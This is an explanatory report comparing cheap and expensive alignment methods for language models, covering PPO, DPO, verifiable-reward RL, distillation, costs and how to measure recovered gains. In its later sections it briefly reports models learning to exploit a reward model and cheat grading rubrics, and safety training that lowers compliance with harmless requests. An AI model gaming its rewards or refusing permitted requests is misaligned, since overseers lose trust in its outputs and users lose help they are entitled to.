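# Which expensive baseline should cheap alignment methods be compared with, now that reasoning models exist?

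## What are the cheap methods, the expensive methods and the baseline?

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues a sentence about the US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then adds Jeb Bush, John McCain and stray calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

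Developers call the further training post-training. Alignment is the part of post-training that aims to make a model act as people intend. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT, counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most of the work discussed here uses a similar definition.

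Cheap alignment methods need little compute, data or engineering. Researchers usually evaluate them by comparison with a procedure that needs more of these resources, called the expensive baseline. They use the comparison to judge how much capability a model loses through alignment (the alignment tax) and whether the cheap method aligns it well enough for a given use. Until about 2024 the expensive baseline was nearly always reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), run with an algorithm called PPO. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the choice of baseline is less obvious.

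### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to answer y after prompt x. SFT adjusts θ to minimise

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y_t is the t-th token of the example answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 on their demonstrations, with about 13,000 prompts.

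The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weights every token of an example equally. It contains no information about which answers to avoid or which of two decent answers people would prefer. SFT on a small dataset is itself a cheap method, and SFT is also the usual first step of the expensive methods.

### RLHF with PPO

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and RLHF exploits this. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From such comparisons developers train a reward model r, which gives each answer a score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to preferences:

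$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing. (DPO depends on this fact.)

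Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which the field calls the policy, to solve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on a certain kind of answer, and its scores are unreliable for answers that are very different. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce text that gets a high score even though it reads badly.

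The remaining piece is the optimiser. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, it works as follows:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them.
2. A further network, the value function or critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer.
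3. The difference between what happened and what the critic expected is the advantage, A. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens with a negative one less so.
4. PPO reuses the batch for several updates, but limits how far they can go.

The limit works through the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

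With ε = 0.2, once a good token has become 20% more probable, making it even more probable doesn't increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm without clipping or a KL penalty averaged −0.39.

The whole procedure is expensive because a standard PPO setup runs four large models at once: the policy, reward model, critic and reference (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*). The policy also has to generate new answers, one token at a time, throughout training.

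### DPO, or how to drop the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without the reward model or the reinforcement learning. The argument is short. For a given prompt x, let b(y) be the probability that a policy gives to answer y, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. For any reward r, mathematicians already knew the exact policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty. Its ratio b_r is

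$$b_r(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

So the best policy takes the reference model and boosts each answer according to its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. Now solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log b_r(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's training loss gives the DPO loss, with y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and b_θ the ratio for the model in training:

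$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log b_\theta(y_w) - \log b_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The language model's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, serve as the reward. Training therefore needs only a policy, a frozen reference model and a set of preference pairs, which someone still has to collect.

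The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under the Bradley–Terry assumption, but not that a finite training run on a fixed dataset reaches it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that a fall in the DPO loss does not guarantee any particular increase in expected reward.

Ordinary DPO is *offline* training because it uses a fixed file of answers that exist before training starts. *Online* training, such as PPO, uses answers the model generates as it learns. DPO can run online too. Lanchantin and colleagues describe a setting, s, which is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Fully online training has s = 1, and offline training never refreshes that model. Online DPO has to generate answers during training and score or check them, which brings back much of the work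 that DPO removed, so the cheap method is offline DPO.

### Checkable rewards and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, introduced it as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning. In the notation of Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, the objective is

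$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\,\big],$$

which is the probability that the final answer y matches the reference answer y*. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests. For mathematics it has to be a little clever, since 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 are all the same answer. The model usually writes out a long chain of thought first, and the program scores only what comes after it. A model trained to work this way is a reasoning model.

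The usual algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its target was PPO's critic, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the last token while the critic must predict it at every token. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's:

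$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If a model gives four answers to a maths problem, one right and three wrong, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The rest of the method is close to PPO, including the clipping, but the KL penalty is in the loss instead of the reward. Lanchantin and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the full formula with 0/1 rewards from a verifier.

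GRPO is an algorithm and RLVR is a source of reward, though the two are easy to confuse. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a trained reward model, and Bhaskar and colleagues use it with a reward model of human preferences. Readers therefore can't tell from a comparison "with GRPO" alone what the expensive model learned to do.

### Prompting, steering and small datasets

Prompting puts instructions or worked examples before the user's text and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It can take very little work. For the InstructGPT comparison, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred the full InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with that prompt 71% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found SFT better than the prompt and PPO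 better than SFT.

Activation steering also leaves the parameters alone, and intervenes in the model's internal computation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations h. Steering adds a fixed vector v, at some strength α, at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Researchers often find the vector v by averaging the model's activations on examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that lack it. Adding v to the model's activations then tends to produce the behaviour. Unlike prompting, this method needs access to the model's internals.

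Small-data fine-tuning is SFT with few, carefully chosen examples. In an early case cited by Ouyang and colleagues, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned language models on a small dataset built around chosen values, and the models' answers then followed those values more closely. After ChatGPT, many researchers tried to approximate RLHF this way. Lambert thinks the literature has since shown repeatedly that RLHF and related methods are hard to do without. But Lambert is talking about efforts where absolute performance matters, and a small dataset might still be enough for a narrower purpose.

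### Three meanings of "baseline"

The papers in this field use the word "baseline" for at least three different things.

- **The starting model** is the model as it stood before the method under test. Besta and colleagues call the reference model in RLHF the "frozen baseline policy", and it is usually the SFT model from which training began.
- **The expensive baseline** is the costlier procedure, or the model it produces, with which researchers compare a cheap method. PPO-based RLHF played this part for DPO.
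- **The reward baseline** is a number inside a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward it observes, and GRPO subtracts the group's average. The subtraction reduces noise in the updates and has nothing to do with comparing methods.

This report asks only which expensive baseline cheap methods should be compared with. Which method serves as the baseline depends on which method is being proposed. In 2022 PPO was the new method, and Ouyang and colleagues compared it with SFT and prompted GPT-3. A year later Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO, and PPO had become the method to match.

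### The share of the gain recovered

Once there is a starting model, a cheap method and an expensive baseline, all scored on the same test, one ratio puts them together:

$$\text{share of the gain recovered} = \frac{\text{cheap} - \text{start}}{\text{expensive} - \text{start}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the cheap method produced no improvement, and 1 (or 100%) means that it matched the expensive baseline. The ratio also works when lower scores are better, because its numerator and denominator both change sign. On tasks where answers should have used only information from a supplied text, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of answers and InstructGPT in 21%. A cheap method that reduced GPT-3's rate to 31% would have recovered half the gain.

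The best-known published version of this ratio is the "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same form. These studies train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measure how close it comes to the same strong model trained on correct labels. Their zero point is the score of the weak supervisor, a different and smaller model, whereas the ratio above uses the score of the starting model itself.

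Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of helpfulness. A cheap method raises the score to 50, while PPO-based RLHF would instead raise it to 60, so the cheap method recovers 10 of the 20 points, or 50%. If someone then develops a better expensive method that reaches 80, the cheap method recovers only 10 of 40 points, or 25%. Its share halves even though the model it produced has not changed.

The test matters as much as the baseline. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B towards the behaviour of a reasoning model that other developers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained model scored 69.5%, the steered model 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, a recovery of about 94%. On the harder MATH500 the same three models scored 61.1%,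 81.8% and 95.8%, and the recovery was about 60%. (This is not a cheap method, by the way. The reasoning model has to run alongside to determine when to steer, and the point of the exercise was to find out what reasoning training teaches.)

The ratio misleads badly in a few situations, such as when its denominator is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a gap between the weak model and the ceiling of 8.2 points on 500 maths problems and 10.8 points on 5,000. A 4-point improvement would count as 49% recovery on the smaller test and 37% on the larger. If the true gap were one point, one question out of 500 would change the recovery by 20 percentage points.

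The share is even more misleading when the expensive baseline scores below the starting model. Suppose the starting model scores 60 and the expensive model scores 58. A cheap method that raises the score to 62 then has a share of −100%, and one that lowers it to 56 has a share of +200%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the metric as invalid in the equivalent case, where the weak model beats the ceiling. That seems right, and the remedy is to report the raw scores.

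Averages over several tests need similar care. Without clipping or a penalty, PPO averaged −0.39 on much the same kind of normalised score. The average was negative because training went very badly on one simulated robot, the half-cheetah.

### Why "the expensive method" no longer names one thing

An expensive baseline can score below the starting model when the expensive and cheap methods have different goals, as PPO-based RLHF and RLVR do. RLHF rewards answers that people would prefer, so a pleasing wrong answer can score higher than a curt correct one. RLVR rewards answers that pass a check. Its objective doesn't cover tone, honesty on open questions or refusing dangerous requests, so a model can get a perfect reward and still be unpleasant or unsafe to talk to.

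Bhaskar and colleagues found that open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a test built from varied user requests. These were small models by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones. Still, it shows how the choice of baseline can make a comparison misleading. A model trained only for mathematics is a very weak baseline for a cheap alignment method on chat, but on mathematics it may make the method look hopeless, even though the method wasn't designed to teach mathematics.

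The vocabulary is confusing because "aligning" can mean different things. Besta and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "aligning" models "with reasoning standards", which is very different from making them helpful, honest and harmless.

Developers also combine RLVR with other training stages. *Tulu 3* applies SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. If a cheap method starts from the pretrained model and the expensive baseline is the finished model, the comparison is with all three stages. Isolating RLVR requires starting the cheap method from the preference-tuned model, and the comparison then tests whether it can replace a stage meant to get more answers right. Hybrid recipes, which combine reasoning or verifiable rewards with preference-based rewards, are another candidate. Bhaskar and colleagues, for instance, have the model reason at length before it replies, then score the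 reply with a preference reward model.

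## What do developers run now, and what does it cost?

OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT had three steps: SFT, training a reward model, and PPO. By 2026 some developers were training a dozen models and then merging them into one. A comparison with "what developers actually run" therefore needs to specify the year, the developer and the training stage.

### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on the open Olmo models, review the main published recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) followed InstructGPT's outline over several rounds, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta dropped online reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, it sampled several answers to every prompt, kept the ones a reward model scored highest,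 and ran SFT and then DPO. The whole procedure was very expensive, although DPO is cheap on its own.

Tülu 3 added RLVR after SFT and DPO in late 2024. Two months later DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the main part of the recipe. DeepSeek's developers first made R1-Zero by running GRPO on a pretrained model with no SFT at all. R1 itself took four stages:

1. SFT on long worked solutions, which the field calls a cold start.
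2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. More SFT, on selected answers from the model so far.
4. More reinforcement learning, this time for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

People often cite R1 as the standard example of RLVR. That description fits R1-Zero much better than the model most people used.

After R1, DPO mostly disappeared from the leading recipes, and developers moved preferences into the rewards for reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that DPO helps most when the SFT data comes from other developers' models and leaves minor flaws, as with Olmo 3, which still uses DPO. Timbers suspects the move away from DPO was partly fashion. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage, which Timbers says produced large gains.

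Alibaba's Qwen3 is a well-documented case of the R1 style. For the largest models, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a cold start, reasoning RL with GRPO, and an SFT stage that teaches the model to answer either with or without a chain of thought. A final stage, General RL, covers more than 20 kinds of task. Its rewards come from fixed rules, from a language model that compares answers with a reference, and from a reward model trained on human preferences, which was the central component of InstructGPT.

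The training stages after reasoning RL raised Qwen3-32B's score from 86.8 to 93.8 on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, fell from 83.8 to 81.4. A cheap method would therefore look better on Arena-Hard, and slightly worse on AIME, if it were compared with the checkpoint after reasoning RL instead of the final model.

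### Merging specialists by distillation

When developers run reinforcement learning on many domains at once, improving one skill tends to weaken another. In December 2025, DeepSeek dealt with this in V3.2 by training six specialist models, running SFT on their outputs, and finishing with one mixed GRPO run. A month later, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described a different way to combine specialists, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra then used MOPD with more than ten teachers each.

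Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a general model with SFT.
2. Make several copies and train each on one domain by reinforcement learning, with whatever reward suits it (unit tests for software, an answer checker for maths). Freeze these specialists. They are the teachers.
3. Return to the SFT model, now the student, and have it answer a prompt.
4. Send the student's answer to the teacher for that domain. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. It only computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
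5. Update the student towards the teacher's probabilities, and repeat with new prompts.

In the simplest version the advantage of token t is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.4. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is about +0.69 and the token becomes more probable, whereas a teacher probability of 0.1 gives an advantage of about −1.39 and makes it less probable. On average these updates shrink the KL divergence between student and teacher, which is zero when both assign the same probabilities.

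GRPO assigns a single advantage to a whole answer, so it doesn't show where a 5,000-token answer went wrong, whereas MOPD gives a separate correction for each token. SFT on the teacher's answers also gives feedback on every token, but the student practises on text it didn't write and may never learn to recover from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes SFT as off-policy and dense, reinforcement learning as on-policy and sparse, and on-policy distillation as on-policy and dense.

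Developers differ on whether to add other rewards at this point. Xiaomi's default for MiMo-V2-Flash adds an outcome reward to the advantage. *Motif 3* (2026) switches verifier rewards off during merging, so anything the student learns about preferences or correctness at that stage has to come through the teachers.

Ma and colleagues measured how much of the teachers' skill MOPD transfers, using Qwen3-30B-A3B in maths, instruction following and software engineering. Their normalised score is the share of each specialist's gain that a method recovers, so the specialist in each domain is the expensive baseline. MOPD recovered 94% on average. One joint reinforcement learning run on all three domains recovered 88%, arithmetic on the specialists' weights 86%, SFT on the specialists' outputs 82%, and plain averaging of the weights 33%.

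MOPD's lead over joint training is less secure than it looks. The maths score comes from two AIME exams with 30 problems each, and the specialist gained only about nine points on them. Since the three-domain average measures the share of the specialists' gains that was recovered, one more correct answer out of 60 would raise it by six percentage points, slightly more than MOPD's lead. Other researchers also doubt that MOPD is necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD and weight merging recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a layer-by-layer calculation, with no training, to combine specialists that share a base model.

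All of these alternatives still need the specialists, and training those is where most of the money goes.

### Where preferences and safety enter

Xiaomi gave MiMo-V2-Flash a dedicated teacher for safety alignment. For helpfulness and safety, a language model scored answers against detailed rubrics and reference answers. On Arena-Hard, though, the best available teacher was the student itself before the merge. After the merge, the student's score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 on hard prompts and fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing. Xiaomi's before-and-after results include no safety test, so they don't show how much of the safety teacher's behaviour the merged model kept.

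NVIDIA similarly used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra in areas that no specialist covered, to limit forgetting (*Branch and Consolidate* (2026)). For its newer MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi trains teachers by SFT on synthetic examples when an open-ended task has no reliable reward (*MiMo-V2.6* (2026)).

Zhipu trained GLM-5 differently, running reasoning RL, agentic RL and general RL in sequence. A final distillation pass then recovered capability from the earlier stages, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*.

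Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the cleanest separation, with only two teachers. The agentic teacher handles mathematics, code and search, while the alignment teacher handles conversation, safety, the model's identity, and when to admit ignorance. Instruction-following tasks go to either teacher with equal probability.

The alignment teacher's training combined checkable rewards, rubrics and a preference reward. For the preference reward, another model compared each answer with a fixed alternative on nine attributes, including correctness, tone and focus. In the first version of the recipe, conversation scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The scores did not collapse in the final version, and human raters preferred Beam to GLM-5.2 56.3% of the time.

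Safety was a small part of this. It made up 1.6% of the examples for the alignment teacher's SFT and 5% of the mixture for its reinforcement learning. Beam's developers tracked how often the model refused harmful requests and how often it complied with harmless ones:

| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests (relative change) | Compliance with harmless requests (relative change) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
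| Merging by MOPD | −4.4% | +9.9% |

If the changes compound, the merged model ended up about 3.5% better than the SFT model on harmful requests and about 1.6% worse on harmless ones. The alignment teacher and the merged model come from the same developer and the same safety data, but a researcher who used the teacher as the expensive baseline would conclude that safety training makes models refuse far too much, while one who used the merged model would see a minor problem.

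### What closed laboratories disclose

Apart from InstructGPT, none of these recipes comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lambert and Timbers can say little about closed recipes in 2024 except that they used many stages of RLHF. Lambert guesses that human preference data is probably still used at the frontier, but that synthetic data plays a much bigger role. Microsoft has outlined its recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, which involves training three specialist models, running SFT on their outputs, and finishing with a run of reinforcement learning.

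Researchers can still use a closed model as a standard of behaviour, by testing whether a cheaply aligned model refuses the same dangerous requests and gives equally useful answers. But they can't tell from this comparison how much of an expensive procedure the cheap method replaces, because outsiders don't have the starting model they would need to compute the share of the gain recovered, and they don't know what each stage cost.

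Open releases have a milder version of the same problem, because developers usually publish the merged model but not the teacher models it came from. Lambert has asked NVIDIA to release some of its teachers so that others can study the merging step.

### Four candidate baselines

The published recipes suggest four things that "the expensive baseline" could mean.

| Baseline | Main source of reward | Example | What the cheap method must match |
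|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | A reward model trained on preferences | InstructGPT | Answers people prefer |
| RLVR alone | A program that checks answers | R1-Zero | Correct answers |
| Reasoning-RL pipeline | Checkers first, then broader rewards | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 | A finished model |
| Hybrid recipe | Checkers and preferences together | Beam's alignment teacher | Correct answers and preferred ones |

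Pipelines and hybrid recipes overlap. Qwen3's pipeline, for example, is loosely a hybrid because it contains a preference reward. But a pipeline includes everything between the pretrained model and the release, including SFT data that may explain much of the result. Here, a hybrid recipe is a training procedure that researchers can run from a chosen starting model with and without the preference reward, so they can isolate the reward's effect.

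MOPD doesn't need a fifth row because a merged model is the final product of a reasoning-RL pipeline, and its teachers may be examples of the other baselines.

### What the stages cost

The most useful published figures come from Yang and colleagues, who compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B further on maths and code. Both started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned from a larger model's answers.

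| Training after the shared checkpoint | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 |

Distillation cost a tenth as much and recovered 154% of reinforcement learning's gain on AIME 2024.

At the frontier the numbers are far larger. Reflection pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, which is at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. Its reinforcement learning campaign ran for another four weeks on up to about 10,500 GPUs, or at most 7.1 million GPU-hours. At full capacity, 82% of those GPUs were generating text and only 18% were updating the model. So reinforcement learning may well have taken more GPU time than pretraining, and up to 390 times as much as the Qwen3-8B run. (Beam is a much larger model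 on newer chips, so the factor is only a rough guide to the difference in scale.)

Most of Beam's total was not spent on alignment. The large run trained its agentic teacher, and the alignment teacher had shorter runs. The price of a small safety dataset is fairly compared with the cost of the stages meant to produce the same behaviour, because Beam's total is mainly the cost of teaching a model to write software.

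The cost of data is harder to estimate. Reflection collected new preference labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, so each round took at least 1,000 judgements. It had to keep collecting labels because annotators' priorities shifted as the model improved, from whether an answer covered everything to whether it stayed focused. Offline DPO on a fixed preference dataset avoids this expense, but the dataset gradually goes out of date.

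The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much compute training takes. Qwen3's reasoning RL stage used only 3,995 problems, and 170 training steps raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. The stage still took a lot of compute because the model had to generate many long answers to each problem.

Engineering adds to the cost. Two people were on call at any time during Reflection's long runs, and its staff kept revising the grading rubrics as the model found new ways to cheat. Lambert recalls that post-training Olmo 3 was close to the limit of what Ai2 could organise, even with a fairly simple recipe. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models and calls the full teaching signal "trivial to write down and expensive to serve". Ma and colleagues found that the teachers added almost no time to training, because they ran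 as separate services while the student was writing. Those services still occupy GPUs, so elapsed time understates the compute used.

The last item is the extra tokens that reasoning adds to each answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 40.1 on AIME 2024 without a chain of thought and 85.7 with one, and Yang and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 tokens per answer on that test. On Arena-Hard it scores 96.1 without one and 95.6 with one, so users who mainly want pleasant, helpful answers may be paying for reasoning they don't need. Training a model on a reasoning model's outputs can make its answers longer too. Distilling R1 into DeepSeek-V2.5 raised the latter's MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and roughly doubled its average answer length, from 769 to 1,510 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)).

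Longer answers can eventually use up the GPU time saved in training. As a rough estimate, if a GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second, a model that writes 1,000 extra tokens per answer uses one more GPU-hour for every 3,600 answers. That would cancel a training saving of 16,000 GPU-hours after about 58 million answers, which is a lot for a research group but not for a popular chatbot. Long prompts also add computation to every answer, because the model has to process them first.

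### Inherited cost

The 1,800 GPU-hours for distilling Qwen3-8B don't include the teacher. The teachers for Qwen3's small models were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and both had been through all four stages of the full recipe. A developer without such a model couldn't have done the distillation for 1,800 GPU-hours, or at all. (The reinforcement learning run inherited some of the same cost, since its starting checkpoint had also learned from a larger model.)

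Inherited cost is the cost of everything expensive that had to exist before a cheap method could run. It can come from the starting model, a teacher model, or the data. For example, researchers who fine-tune an existing reasoning model on a small safety dataset such as STAR-1 inherit the cost of training that model. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data consists of answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models, so an "SFT-only" version of Olmo 3 would still depend partly on other companies' reinforcement learning.

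Sample counts can also leave out the training of the teacher. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, MOPD reached its teacher's level on instruction following after about 25,000 samples, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 to get close. The smaller figure covers only the student. It excludes the reinforcement learning used to train the specialist teacher, and joint training needs no such teacher. Training-free merging is the extreme case, because it takes only a few hundred answers per teacher and almost no compute once all the teachers have been trained.

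For a developer deciding what to do next with a model it already has, the right number is the additional cost, not the full inherited cost. Alibaba used its two large models to teach six smaller ones, but it would presumably have built the large ones anyway. Someone who downloads an open model pays nothing for its training.

The per-student figure can't support the claim that expensive training is unnecessary, because it leaves out the teacher's training. Suppose distillation saves 16,000 GPU-hours per student, but the developer first has to use 160,000 GPU-hours to train a teacher that has no other use. The developer breaks even at the tenth student. With only one student, distillation uses almost ten times as many GPU-hours as the training it replaced.

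### Replacing expensive training or adding to it

A cheap method replaces an expensive stage if it achieves a similar result when applied to the model as it was before that stage. It supplements the stage if it improves a model that has already been through it. Much of the confusion about cheap alignment comes from treating evidence that a method supplements a stage as evidence that it can replace the stage.

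Four scores are enough to tell how well a cheap method works as a replacement for the expensive stage and as a supplement to it: the starting model alone, with the cheap method, with the expensive stage, and with both. Suppose these are 40, 50, 60 and 62. The cheap method recovers half of the expensive stage's gain as a replacement and adds two points as a supplement. A paper that reports only the rise from 60 to 62 has shown that the method is a useful finishing step, but not that anyone could skip the expensive stage. In this example, using the cheap method instead would lower the score from 60 to 50.

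DPO was originally a candidate for replacing PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues started from models that had not been through RLHF. Using DPO on a released reasoning model only supplements the training the model has already had. A system prompt for a finished chatbot is also a supplement, however well it works.

### Matching the budgets

Two methods that start from the same model may still have different budgets. In the Qwen3-8B comparison, reinforcement learning used ten times the GPU-hours and still lost, so a smaller budget for it would hardly have changed the ranking. Results are harder to interpret when the expensive method scores higher, as it usually does, because part of its lead may come from the larger budget alone. Researchers can check by giving the cheap method more data, more training and more attempts at tuning until its cost is similar, and by plotting score against cost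 for both methods. If the cheap method's curve flattens well below the expensive one's, the difference comes from the method.

The cost of a method should include the runs spent tuning it. Reflection's developers had 318 post-training runs to draw on when they tested a way to forecast how rewards would improve. An expensive baseline may have been refined over hundreds of earlier attempts, while an academic group might run its cheap method five times, which biases the comparison toward the baseline. The opposite bias is also common, when researchers tune their own method carefully and run the baseline once with default settings.

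Both models should also have the same token limit at test time. A model without a long chain of thought can use its tokens to generate several answers and take a vote. DeepSeek-V3 improved this way with no extra training. As a judge of other models' answers, it scored 87.0 on the RewardBench test with one attempt and 89.6 with a majority vote over six. If a reasoning model beats a cheaply aligned one only when it writes ten times as much, the comparison should include the cheaply aligned model's score with ten attempts.

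A GPU-hour represents different amounts of computation on different chips, so a study that compares its compute use with published figures should also give the hardware, or convert to arithmetic operations. Annotators' and engineers' hours don't convert neatly into either unit. It's better to list them separately, since a university with free labour and few GPUs will weigh labour against compute very differently from a company with paid staff and many GPUs.

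## Is PPO-based RLHF still the right comparison for DPO?

Rafailov and colleagues meant DPO to replace PPO-based RLHF, but by early 2024 the evidence that it could was mixed. DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues tried to explain this mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They concluded that DPO has a weakness PPO mostly avoids, and that PPO needs careful tuning to perform well.

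In later work, switching from offline to online training usually changes the result more than switching between PPO and another online algorithm. So the expensive baseline for offline DPO should be a well-tuned online method, but it seldom has to be PPO.

### What the DPO loss leaves out

Xu and colleagues give a small counter-example. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives y₃. The preference data contain a single comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. If the trained model gives y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, the DPO loss is

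$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

The DPO loss is at its minimum when b = 0, for any a above zero. A model that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ the other 90% therefore reaches the minimum, although no annotator looked at y₃. PPO can't produce that model, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives.

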